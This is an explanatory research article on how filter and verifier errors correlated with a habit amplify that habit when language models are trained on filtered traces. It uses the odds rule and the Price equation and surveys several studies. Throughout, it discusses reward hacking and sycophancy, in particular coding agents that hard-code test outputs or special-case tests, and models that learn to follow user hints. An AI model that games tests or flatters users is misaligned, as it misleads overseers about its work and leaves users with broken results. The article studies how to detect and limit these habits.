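# How verifier and rater errors that correlate with a habit amplify it when models are trained on filtered traces

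## Trace filtering, habits and labeling errors

Language models first learn from text that people wrote, but much of their later training uses text that models wrote. In trace filtering, developers give a model a batch of tasks, check the results, and train a model on the attempts that pass. A trace is the record of one attempt, including the prompt, the model's reasoning, any actions it took (such as opening a file or running a command), and its final output. The filter is whatever decides which traces to keep. It can be a verifier, which is an automatic checker such as a suite of software tests, a program that compares an answer with a key, or a second language model acting as a judge. It can also rely on raters, who are people whose ratings or choices between answers serve as labels.

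Filters accept some bad work and reject some good work. A developer needs to know how often they make these mistakes and whether the mistakes favor a particular habit.

### One turn of the cycle

The steps are easy to see in coding agents, which are language models that repair or extend a software project by issuing commands. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes how the team builds tasks from bug fixes that programmers published on GitHub. A program separates each repair from the tests that came with it, then returns the project to its broken state. The tests must fail on the broken project and pass on the repaired one. The model then attempts the repair, usually several times, and the tests mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.

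In trace filtering, the traces that pass the filter become training data. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each word in those traces, given the words before it. The fine-tuned model then attempts the next batch, and its traces go through the filter.

A model trained on a trace learns from all of it, including the steps that led to the fix. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes filtering on test results as common practice for open coding agents and compares two traces that passed the tests on the same task. One reaches the fix in 36 steps, while the other takes 73 and is full of interrupted commands and killed processes. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on 1,024 orderly passing traces and another on 1,024 disorderly ones, the orderly set produced the better agent, which suggests that models pick up the way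 of working as well as the answer.

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, runs this cycle on its Composer model, with users in effect acting as raters. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a loop that collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and checks the result for regressions. It can ship a new version as often as every five hours. Other developers train a weaker model on traces from a stronger one, without feeding the results back into the stronger model. The filter plays the same role there, but habits pass from teacher to student.

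### Hard filters, best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The simplest method is a hard filter, which either keeps or drops each trace. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, used a small model to sample 192 solutions to each of 100 counting problems, kept those whose final number was right, removed duplicates and fine-tuned on the remaining solutions. About a third of the problems were hard for the model, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions in the final set. So a filter changes the mix of problems in the training data even when it labels solutions correctly.

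Best-of-n keeps the top-scoring of n attempts at each task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this name only for picking an answer at the moment of use, which leaves the model unchanged, and calls it rejection sampling when developers train on the selected answers. If every attempt at a task is poor, best-of-n still keeps one of them, while a hard filter with a fixed standard would keep none. The textbook gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. Taking the best answer per prompt keeps an answer scored 0.6 from the lowest-scoring prompt, but taking the five best answers overall drops that prompt and keeps two answers from the highest-scoring one.

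Reinforcement learning needs no separate set of kept traces. It raises the probability of rewarded attempts and lowers that of the others. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, the model makes several attempts at one prompt and the verifier gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The update then weights each attempt by its advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

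If the verifier accepts 2 of 8 attempts, each accepted one gets a weight of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If it accepts all eight or none, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to natural selection, because kinds of attempt that score above the group's average become more frequent. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) interprets a plain version with rewards of +1 and −1 as fine-tuning on the accepted attempts combined with unlearning of the rejected ones, and in that sense reinforcement learning is a soft filter.

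GRPO can also optimize a model more strongly than hard filtering with the same verifier. On identical prompts, Chaudhry's GRPO models solved 77.8% of test problems, while the models from one round of hard filtering solved 66.9%. Three rounds of filtering, each sampling from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of that 10.9-point gap. Xiong and colleagues, who resampled throughout training, found a smaller gap on three sets of math problems (an average of 56.3% for GRPO and 52.3% for filtering), so the difference depends a good deal on the setup.

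GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes training as raising the likelihood of behaviors that correlate with correct answers, but this holds only to the extent that the verifier is right. One of Chaudhry's control runs demonstrated this by rewarding any solution that stated a final answer, right or wrong. The share of solutions with an explicit answer line rose from 77% to 99%, while accuracy on the test problems fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. This was a single run on one small model.

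### Why developers filter at all

An alternative to filtering is to train on every trace, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Terminal-Universe*. They rebuilt software workspaces from old traces, wrote new tasks for them, and had a strong model, Qwen3.7-Max, attempt each task. An agent wrote tests for every task, and the filter kept a trace only if it passed all the tests for its task. The student, a smaller model called Qwen3.5-27B, scored 46.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, before any of this training.

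The tasks that spanned two codebases were hard even for the teacher, which passed 49.2% of them. The student scored 55.4% when trained on the about 3,500 passing traces and 53.2% when trained on all 7,100. On easier tasks within one workspace, where the teacher passed 72.3%, filtering made almost no difference (56.4% against 56.0%). Each score is an average over six runs that varied by two or three points, so the 2.2-point gap is modest evidence that failed traces do harm. There is still a practical reason to filter, since the student did at least as well with half the data.

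The two training sets in that comparison differ in size. *Dockerless* (2026), a paper about a verifier that judges code without setting up each project to run, holds the size fixed. Training on the 4,000 traces its verifier ranked highest gave 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, compared with 58.2% for 4,000 random traces. Training on the full pool of 16,000 did not improve on the starting model.

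### Habits, true quality and error rates

A habit is a recognizable behavior that recurs across tasks, such as writing code that special-cases the tests or agreeing with whatever the user believes. The letter p stands for the share of traces that show it. *The Verification Horizon* reports an automated review of one Qwen model's traces, which found code fitted to the visible tests in 30.0% of them, searches through the project's history in 21.1%, and retrieval of an existing solution in 4.3%. Not all habits are bad, and many traces in which a model habitually rereads the same file end in a correct fix.

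A trace's true quality is whether it does what the task intended. Treating quality as either good or bad is simplest, though someone has to decide what was intended. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a verifier makes an error when it accepts a correct answer that rests on flawed steps. The share of good traces is q1 among traces with the habit and q0 among those without it.

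Crossing true quality with the filter's verdict gives four outcomes:

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Good trace | True positive (rate T) | False negative (rate 1 − T) |
| Bad trace | False positive (rate F) | True negative (rate 1 − F) |

The true positive rate, T, is the share of good traces that the filter accepts, and the false positive rate, F, is the share of bad traces it accepts. F is easy to confuse with the share of accepted traces that are bad, which can be far larger. For example, if 100 of 1,000 attempts at hard tasks are good, a filter with T = 0.9 and F = 0.2 accepts 90 good traces and 180 bad ones, so two thirds of the training data is bad.

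Youden's index, J = T − F, combines the two rates. It equals 1 for a perfect filter, 0 for one that accepts good and bad traces at the same rate, and less than 0 for one that accepts bad traces at a higher rate. The filter in the example has a J of 0.7, which seems respectable despite the output described earlier.

Different types of filters make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, where a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. In the notation above, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

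### Independent and habit-correlated errors

T and F are averages over all traces, so they can hide differences between traces with and without the habit. Splitting them by behavior gives T1 and F1 for traces with the habit and T0 and F0 for traces without it. An error is independent of the habit if its probability depends only on true quality, so that F1 = F0 and T1 = T0. It is habit-correlated if, at the same true quality, its probability differs between traces with and without the habit. For instance, tests that cover only a few cases may pass incorrect code that special-cases them, and a person may rate a flattering answer too highly.

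*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) makes a closely related distinction between random and systematic errors. Errors are random if, given the true verdict, they depend on neither the question nor the answer, and systematic otherwise. Independence from a habit is a weaker requirement than randomness, because it concerns only one behavior. For example, a checker that rejects "0.5" when its key holds "1/2" errs systematically. Its errors correlate strongly with a habit of writing decimals but may be unrelated to flattery.

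The comparison must be between traces of the same true quality, because a habit can be overrepresented among false positives even when the filter doesn't favor it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 traces show a habit that is usually a mistake, and only 10% of them are good, compared with 70% of the other 800. Let the filter accept 90% of good traces and 20% of bad ones, chosen at random regardless of the habit. There are 180 bad traces with the habit and 240 without it, so the filter produces 36 false positives with the habit and 48 without it. The habit appears in 20% of all traces but 43% of the false positives. Anyone who read through the false positives would suspect the filter of favoring the habit, but it accepted the same share of bad traces with and without it. The habit is overrepresented because traces that show it are more often bad.

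Pass rates can also mislead in the opposite direction. If F1 rises to 60% and nothing else changes, the filter is three times as likely to accept a bad trace with the habit as a bad trace without it. Yet it accepts 63% of all traces with the habit and 69% of those without, so on pass rates alone the habit still looks like a handicap. (Whether the habit then becomes more common is a separate question, which depends on those overall acceptance rates.) The same problem arises with real data. In the Qwen figures, traces with code fitted to the visible tests passed 51.6% of the time, against 60.0% for all traces. That could mean that the tests have the same error rates on such code as on any other and more of it is bad, or that they pass bad code of this kind more often and even more of it is bad. Distinguishing the two requires an audit, a more expensive check that establishes the true quality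 of a sample of traces.

If a filter's errors favor traces that show a habit, the pass rate may rise while the model picks up an unwanted behavior. That behavior may carry over to later models, since each may start from the one before. The filter's overall error rate would not reveal the problem, because two filters with the same rate can spread their false positives very differently.

Some errors depend on the task and not on how the model reached its answer. A wrong entry in an answer key, for example, rewards the same wrong answer whatever reasoning led to it. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of training on weak code tests, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to code with real bugs, and these bugs clustered on tasks that could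 have been identified in advance.

Errors that depend on the task can look like errors that correlate with the habit. Suppose a model special-cases tests mostly on hard tasks, and the hard tasks also have the weakest tests. F1 will exceed F0 when all tasks are pooled, even though the tests on any single task pass all bad traces at the same rate. A hard filter applied to the pooled traces will keep too many from the tasks with weak tests, and therefore too many that show the habit. Best-of-n and GRPO compare attempts at the same task, where weak tests don't favor the habit over other bad work.

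## How a filter changes the frequency of a habit

A habit becomes more common in the training data when the filter accepts a larger share of the traces that show it than of the traces that don't. If the new model reproduces the frequencies in its data, the habit becomes more common in the model too. A few lines of algebra prove this and separate out the part of the change that comes from the filter's errors.

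### The odds rule

Suppose a share p of the traces show the habit. Let A1 be the share of these that the filter accepts, and A0 the share that it accepts of the rest. (Neither has anything to do with the advantage in GRPO.) Out of N traces, a hard filter keeps N × p × A1 with the habit and N × (1 − p) × A0 without it, so the habit's share of the kept traces is

p′ = p × A1 / [p × A1 + (1 − p) × A0]

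The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of traces with the habit for each trace without it. Dividing the first count by the second gives

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (A1 / A0)

Filtering multiplies the habit's odds by the acceptance ratio R = A1/A0, where A1 is the share of traces with the habit that the filter accepts and A0 is the share of traces without it. The habit becomes more common if R is above 1 and less common if R is below 1. The filter's strictness doesn't change this effect if the ratio stays the same. A filter that accepts 2% of traces with the habit and 1% of the others doubles the odds, and so does one that accepts 90% and 45%.

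In the earlier example, where the filter favored a habit among bad traces, it accepted 63% of all traces with the habit and 69% of all traces without it. R is therefore 0.91, and the habit still becomes rarer, falling from 20% of the traces to 18.6%.

To predict how often the new model will show the habit, we have to assume that it copies the frequencies in its training data. Some theory supports this assumption. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the words in its data by minimizing a penalty called cross-entropy. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves that minimizing the expected penalty over a collection of texts recovers that collection's next-word probabilities, or the closest ones the model can represent. Filtered traces are a collection of texts, so a fully trained model should show the habit at the rate p′. In practice, fine-tuning starts from an existing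 model and often makes only a few passes over the data, so the rate may move only part of the way from p to p′.

Chance also changes a habit's frequency. In the simplest model that Riis analyzes, a form of text with frequency p is missing from a batch of M independent draws with probability (1 − p)^M, even if nothing selects against it. A habit found in one trace in 1,000 thus has about a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 traces drawn at random. If it is absent, the next model gets no examples of it. Its expected frequency stays the same because it is overrepresented in other batches.

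The copying assumption also requires the new model to answer by sampling from its probabilities. Under greedy decoding, where the model always takes the most likely next word, a small difference in probability can determine whether a habit always appears or never does. For example, if the model must either special-case a test or solve the problem, it never special-cases when it gives that option a probability of 40%, and always does when the probability is 60%.

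### The Price equation

The same result can be written as a change in frequency. Let P(accepted) be the filter's overall acceptance rate, p × A1 + (1 − p) × A0. Subtracting p from p′ and simplifying gives

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(A1 − A0) / P(accepted)

The numerator is a covariance. Give each trace a number h, which is 1 if it shows the habit and 0 if not, and a number a, which is 1 if the filter accepts it and 0 if not. The covariance of h and a is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

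Cov(h, a) = p × A1 − p × P(accepted) = p(1 − p)(A1 − A0)

The change in the habit's frequency is therefore Cov(h, a) / P(accepted).

Evolutionary biologists know this formula as the Price equation. *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) showed that the change in a gene's frequency between generations equals the covariance between an individual's number of offspring and the gene's frequency in that individual, divided by the average number of offspring. In trace filtering, an accepted trace has one "offspring" and a rejected trace has none. One of the paper's own examples is close to a filter. If students' chances of passing a course vary with IQ, and the course doesn't change their IQs, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who pass.

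Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the equation's covariance term "selection" and its second term "transmission". Transmission is the average difference between parent and offspring, with each parent weighted by its contribution to the next generation. In trace filtering, transmission is any change training makes to the habit's frequency beyond copying the kept traces, so it is zero under the copying assumption.

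Biologists have argued for years about whether the Price equation is informative. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, agrees with critics that it is a tautology, but values it for separating selection from everything else that changes a population. Gardner adds that predicting what a population will do takes a more specific model. Similarly, when traces are filtered, the covariance always gives the habit's share of the kept traces, by arithmetic, but a forecast of the next model's behavior is only as good as the copying assumption.

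### Merit and error

The direction of the change depends on the gap A1 − A0, and the gap mixes two things. A filter may accept traces with the habit less often because they are worse, or more often because its errors favor them. To separate the two, write each acceptance rate in terms of true quality:

A1 = q1 × T1 + (1 − q1) × F1

A0 = q0 × T0 + (1 − q0) × F0

Here q1 and q0 are the shares of good traces with and without the habit, and T and F are the true and false positive rates for each kind of trace. Now imagine a filter that treats traces with the habit exactly as it treats the others. It would accept q1 × T0 + (1 − q1) × F0 of them. Adding this quantity to the difference A1 − A0, subtracting it again and collecting terms gives

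A1 − A0 = (T0 − F0)(q1 − q0) + q1(T1 − T0) + (1 − q1)(F1 − F0)

The first term is merit, the gap that would remain if the filter had the same error rates for traces with and without the habit. It is negative for a habit that usually goes with bad work, as long as the filter accepts good traces more often than bad ones. The other two terms are habit-correlated error. One comes from the filter accepting good traces more often when they show the habit, and the other from it doing the same with bad traces. For a habit that is usually a mistake, 1 − q1 is close to 1, so almost all of any difference in false positive rates carries into the gap.

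With independent error, T1 = T0 and F1 = F0, so both error terms vanish:

A1 − A0 = J(q1 − q0)

A perfect filter would produce a gap of q1 − q0. Independent error multiplies this gap by Youden's index, J. While J is positive, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign, so a bad habit still declines, though more slowly. If J is zero, the habit's frequency doesn't change, and if J is negative, the filter selects for whatever correlates with bad work. Gupta and Joshi give the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, where subtracting the group's average reward removes F and leaves a signal scaled by J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which affects the speed of the change but not its direction.

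For a hard filter with independent error, R depends on F as well as J. It equals (F + J × q1) / (F + J × q0), which reduces to q1/q0, the value for a perfect filter, when F is zero. A checker that rejects half of all good traces at random but never accepts a bad one therefore keeps the same mix of habits as a perfect filter, but only half as many traces.

False negatives make a habit more common if they occur mainly among traces without it. Suppose half of the traces are good, both with and without the habit, and the filter accepts 15% of bad traces in either group. If it accepts 95% of good traces with the habit but only 80% of good traces without it, then A1 is 0.55, A0 is 0.475 and R is 1.16. The habit becomes more common even though it does not make traces better and false positives do not favor it.

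Filter errors are likely to change how often a model uses a particular answer format. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected over differences in language, formatting or notation. Egashira and colleagues made a verifier for arithmetic problems reject correct answers that contained a common mark for displayed equations. The model first learned to omit the mark and then reached about the same accuracy as with a clean verifier. This habit did little harm, but the same process would favor a harmful habit if the checker kept rejecting good work that lacked it.

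### Two filters with the same error rates

Suppose a coding agent produces 10,000 traces, and 5% of them show a test-gaming habit, such as hard-coding the expected outputs of the visible tests. Half of the traces without the habit are good (q0 = 0.50), but only a tenth of those with it are (q1 = 0.10). In those good traces with the habit, the agent may have solved the problem and also added the special cases.

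Filters A and B both accept 95% of good traces, with or without the habit, and 15% of bad traces overall. Filter A's errors are independent of the habit. Filter B accepts 90% of bad traces with the habit, because special-casing tends to pass tests, so it must accept a smaller share of the other bad traces to have the same overall rate. B accepts 15% of the 5,200 bad traces, or 780. Of these, 0.90 × 450 = 405 have the habit. The other 375 come from the 4,750 bad traces without it, so F0 is 375/4,750, or 0.079.

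The table gives the expected counts, which is why some of them are fractions:

| | With the habit | Without the habit | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces entering the filter | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Good | 50 | 4,750 | 4,800 |
| Bad | 450 | 4,750 | 5,200 |
| Good traces accepted by A | 47.5 | 4,512.5 | 4,560 |
| Bad traces accepted by A | 67.5 | 712.5 | 780 |
| Good traces accepted by B | 47.5 | 4,512.5 | 4,560 |
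| Bad traces accepted by B | 405 | 375 | 780 |

Filter A accepts 115 of the 500 traces with the habit and 5,225 of the 9,500 without it, so A1 = 0.23, A0 = 0.55 and R = 0.418. One round of filtering reduces the habit's share from 5% of the original traces to 2.2% of the training data (115 of 5,340). A perfect filter would have accepted 4,800 traces, 50 of them with the habit, for a share of about 1.0%.

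Filter B accepts 452.5 traces with the habit and 4,887.5 without it, so A1 = 0.905, A0 = 0.514 and R = 1.76. The habit rises to 8.5% of accepted traces (452.5/5,340). In batches of this size, sampling noise would typically move either filter's result by less than half a percentage point, so it can't account for the difference between them.

In the three-term split, the reversal comes from the false positive term. For filter A, the merit term accounts for the whole gap, 0.80 × (0.10 − 0.50) = −0.32. For filter B, the merit term is 0.871 × (−0.40) = −0.348, slightly more negative than for A because B is better at rejecting ordinary bad traces. The true positive rates are equal, so their term is zero. The false positive term is 0.90 × (0.90 − 0.079) = +0.739, which brings the total to +0.391.

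The split above depends on its baseline, which is the error rates for traces without the habit. If we instead used B's error rates for traces with the habit, merit would be only −0.02 and error +0.41, because B accepts good and bad traces at nearly the same rate when the habit is present. The total, and so the direction of the change, is the same with either baseline.

How much must B favor the habit before it spreads? At the break-even point, A1 equals A0. Keeping B's other rates fixed, this means

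0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × F1 = 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.079

which gives F1 = 0.466, or about 0.47. Below that, the habit declines even though B accepts bad traces with it several times as often as other bad traces. Above it, the habit spreads. (If F0 instead rises as F1 falls, so that the overall F stays at 15%, the break-even point is slightly higher, at 0.49.) Errors in the true positive rate would need to be drastic to have the same effect. Filter A would have to accept only 31% of good traces without the habit, instead of 95%, before the habit stopped declining.

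The two filters are identical on any measure that ignores the habit. Each accepts 4,560 good traces and 780 bad ones, and rejects 240 good traces and 4,420 bad ones. Both have an accuracy of 89.8% and a Youden's index of 0.80, and 14.6% of the traces each one keeps are bad. A developer who audited a large random sample of verdicts and calculated only these overall figures would have no reason to prefer A to B. But the filters differ in which bad traces they accept. Traces with the habit make up 9% of A's false positives and 52% of B's.

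Improving B's accuracy could make the habit spread faster, even though fewer bad traces reach the training set. Suppose a developer adds tests that catch more ordinary bugs but no special-casing, and the overall F falls from 15% to 10%. F1 stays at 0.90, so B still passes the 405 false positives with the habit, but only 115 without it. A0 drops to 0.487, R rises from 1.76 to 1.86, and the habit makes up 8.9% of the training data.

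B amplifies rare habits too. The frequency p does not appear in the break-even equation, so B multiplies the odds by 1.76 whether the habit starts at 5% or 0.5%. But the problem is harder to detect when the habit is rare. If the habit starts at 0.5% and F1 and F0 stay at 0.90 and 0.079, the filter's overall false positive rate is 8.6%, compared with 7.9% for a filter that doesn't favor the habit. Few audits could detect that difference without looking at the habit separately. The first round adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the habit's frequency, but this increase would matter more if the same filter were used again on the next model's traces.

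### Does training follow the formula?

A version of the Price equation also applies to reinforcement learning. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) weight each prompt-answer pair by the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in any behavior is then the covariance between this weight and the behavior. There is no transmission term for behavior that is visible in the text, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The weights are known only after the update, so this version of the equation accounts for a change exactly but doesn't forecast it. The odds rule can forecast a change from the filter's verdicts if copying holds.

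To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs the hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time. After 100 updates, the researchers measured how much a wrong hint shifted the model's answers toward the hinted option. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints. In every condition, the sum of the covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change, where a change of 1 means going from ignoring wrong hints to always following them.

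The verifier in this experiment made no errors, yet it amplified a habit of agreeing with the user. When hints are usually right, answers that agree with them are more often correct than other answers (q1 is greater than q0), so even a perfect filter selects for agreement. Hints that were right 25% of the time gave agreement no advantage, which fits with the sample question having four options, since a random guess would be right equally often. An R above 1 therefore doesn't prove that the filter is faulty. A habit that makes correct answers more likely on the training tasks can still do harm on other tasks.

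The equation also held for internal features, which are patterns of activity inside the model. Soubki and colleagues followed 15 of them through 20 updates on math word problems, and the estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. They had to freeze the early layers of the network, where they measured the features, a restriction few developers would accept in a real training run. Otherwise the same text could have produced different activity after each update, and the transmission term would no longer have been zero.

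Such close agreement is expected from an identity, and it mainly shows that the researchers sampled well enough to measure it. A harder test is to calculate a covariance before training and see whether the model changes as predicted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, did this with reward models, which are networks trained to score answers as a rater would. They altered a reward model to value headings, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources more or less. Then they calculated the covariance between each feature and the change in score, using answers from the model they were about to train.

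The forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which they were consistent across six starting models. They also explained 82% of the size of the changes after 200 steps, with one scale factor per feature fitted to the results. Wang and colleagues left out two of the eight altered reward models because training on them made the answers grow uncontrollably long. So the covariance helps predict changes before training, at least for formatting. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives related covariance formulas for best-of-n and for models tilted toward high-reward answers.

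The forecasts were less accurate for a more complicated quantity, the gap between the reward model's score and the score from stronger judges. Over the first 30 steps, the covariance ranked the altered reward models almost correctly by their effect on this gap (a rank correlation of 0.94). By step 200 the ranking had reversed, though it stayed accurate for a few real upgrades of the reward model. The covariance describes the model that produced the samples, which differs from the model in training after enough updates.

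### When the model does not copy its data

The clearest failure of the copying assumption comes from an experiment with no false positives. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes coding problems with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one. The experimenters told GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it did so in 28% of its attempts. They then used a judge model to remove these attempts from the training set and checked the result by hand, so that only attempts without special-casing remained.

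The habit never appeared in this data, so the odds rule predicts it should disappear. Ordinary fine-tuning on the traces reduced special-casing. But when the experimenters removed the instruction about passing the tests from the training prompts, the model special-cased more often after fine-tuning than before. The increase was nearly as large as the one from ordinary training on special-cased solutions alone.

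The reasoning that came before the code probably explains this. Half of the traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. With the instruction gone from the prompt, the training data showed a model paying attention to the tests without being asked to. The new model apparently copied that, which led it to special-case. Other OpenAI models trained on the same traces also special-cased more when the instruction was missing than when it was present, so the result doesn't depend on a model learning from its own text. The experimenters tried only this coding task and a multiple-choice variant, and they are almost certain that this is not why today's leading models game tests. Still, a developer who counts a habit only in final outputs can miss a related habit elsewhere in the trace, and missing it is more dangerous when the prompts change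 between sampling and training.

Training can also produce behavior that is absent from the data. Soubki and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior then showed broader kinds that were not part of the training task. The odds rule cannot predict such behavior, because zero odds stay at zero whatever R is.

Developers can measure how far a new model departs from copying the kept traces by running it on the same tasks and subtracting the habit's frequency in the kept traces from its frequency in the model's output. The difference is the transmission term of the Price equation, plus sampling noise. If it is close to zero, R is a good guide to the next round of training on similar data. If it is large, fixing the filter's errors may not be enough to stop the habit from spreading.

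## Errors independent of the habit

When a filter's errors are independent of a habit, they multiply the gap in acceptance rates between traces with and without the habit by Youden's index, J. As long as J is positive, a habit that makes traces worse should still decline, but more slowly. Most experiments with random errors are consistent with this, though in some the model performed worse than one trained on clean rewards. In one case, a habit spread even though the rewards were entirely random.

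### Good and bad answers as competing types

Rad and colleagues work out what random errors do to a model trained with GRPO. They treat the answers to one prompt as a population with a good type and a bad type. Let b be the share of bad answers. The verifier accepts a share a = T − J × b of all answers, so its rewards have a standard deviation of σ = √(a(1 − a)). It accepts good answers more often than bad ones by J, and GRPO divides rewards by σ, so a good answer's average advantage exceeds a bad one's by J/σ. The bad share then changes at the rate

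db/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [b(1 − b)]²

where η is the learning rate. Only J can be negative on the right-hand side, so its sign determines the direction. If J is above zero, bad answers die out. At zero nothing but chance moves them, and below zero they take over. The squared factor makes progress slow when nearly all answers are good or nearly all are bad, and a model that never produces a good answer cannot learn at all.

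Rad and colleagues describe the effect of noise when J is positive as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. If half of the answers are bad and the two error rates are equal, noise leaves σ unchanged, and a J of 0.5 halves the speed of learning. The same reasoning applies to habits, since the average advantage of traces with a habit exceeds that of other traces by J(q1 − q0)/σ.

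In this model, when there are several kinds of good answer, the kind that is most common at the start crowds out the others under GRPO, even with a perfect verifier. Hard filtering with exact copying would not change their proportions. So GRPO may spread a habit that most good answers share, even if the habit doesn't affect quality and the filter makes no errors.

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against tests, then randomly flipped verdicts at rates they controlled. They did five training runs of 1,410 steps at each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

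| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed at the point given by the equation. The near-total collapse at −0.1 may be partly due to the training software, which gave zero reward to answers that exceeded the length limit and so added false negatives. None of the noisy runs reached the clean run's accuracy in the time available. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the direction of learning, but much weaker evidence that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training.

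### False positives and false negatives at equal J

At a J of 0.3, the verifier that made only false positives raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while the one that made only false negatives raised it by 3.2. Rad and colleagues link this difference to the speed of learning late in training, but their formulas make late learning faster when there are no false negatives, which would favor the verifier that had the smaller gain.

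The early phase fits better. With 12.8% good answers, the verifier that makes only false negatives accepts about 4% of answers, which gives a σ of 0.19. The one that makes only false positives accepts about 74%, for a σ of 0.44. Bad answers should therefore decline about 2.3 times as fast at first under the verifier that makes only false negatives. (This treats all the problems as equally hard, so it is only a rough check.)

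The order reverses once more than half of the answers are good. That might explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, which trained two even smaller Qwen models on GSM8K, found that false negatives did more harm than false positives. Small models probably solve a larger share of GSM8K's grade-school word problems than of Rad's coding tasks.

Under a hard filter, the asymmetry is larger and does not reverse, because random false negatives only reduce the amount of data. For a habit with q1 = 0.10 and q0 = 0.50, a perfect filter has an acceptance ratio of 0.20. At J = 0.3, a filter that makes only false negatives has the same ratio, while one that makes only false positives has a ratio of 0.86 and barely reduces the habit.

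### Older results on noisy labels

The condition that J be positive predates language models. In *Learning from Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied a learner whose yes-or-no labels are each flipped with a fixed probability. They proved that, given enough examples, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels still works at any flip rate below one half. With equal error rates, J is 1 − 2 × flip rate, so J is positive at exactly those flip rates. Their bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to 1/J², so a J of 0.5 calls for about four times as much data as a J of 1.

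In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) let the two flip rates differ and required only that they sum to less than 1, which is again the condition that J is positive. Both results assume that the probability of a flip depends only on the example's true label.

### How much random error models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems. They reversed the rewards for all attempts at randomly chosen questions. With clean rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2, accuracy still peaked at 72.02%. At 50%, training failed, as the theory predicts.

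Those figures may overstate the model's tolerance for wrong verdicts, because much of the improvement didn't depend on correct ones. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded stock phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the model began repeating its reasoning until it hit the length limit. Apparently Qwen could already do most of this math and mainly needed training to work through it step by step.

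In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a similar test on code. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each and scored it on 90 others, mainly by the share of tests passed. Runs without added errors averaged 89.0 out of 100 late in training. When they reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts, the average stayed within 1 point of that at flip rates up to 20%, lost 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is wider than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A penalty for badly formatted answers stayed in place throughout, so part of the reward was never noisy.

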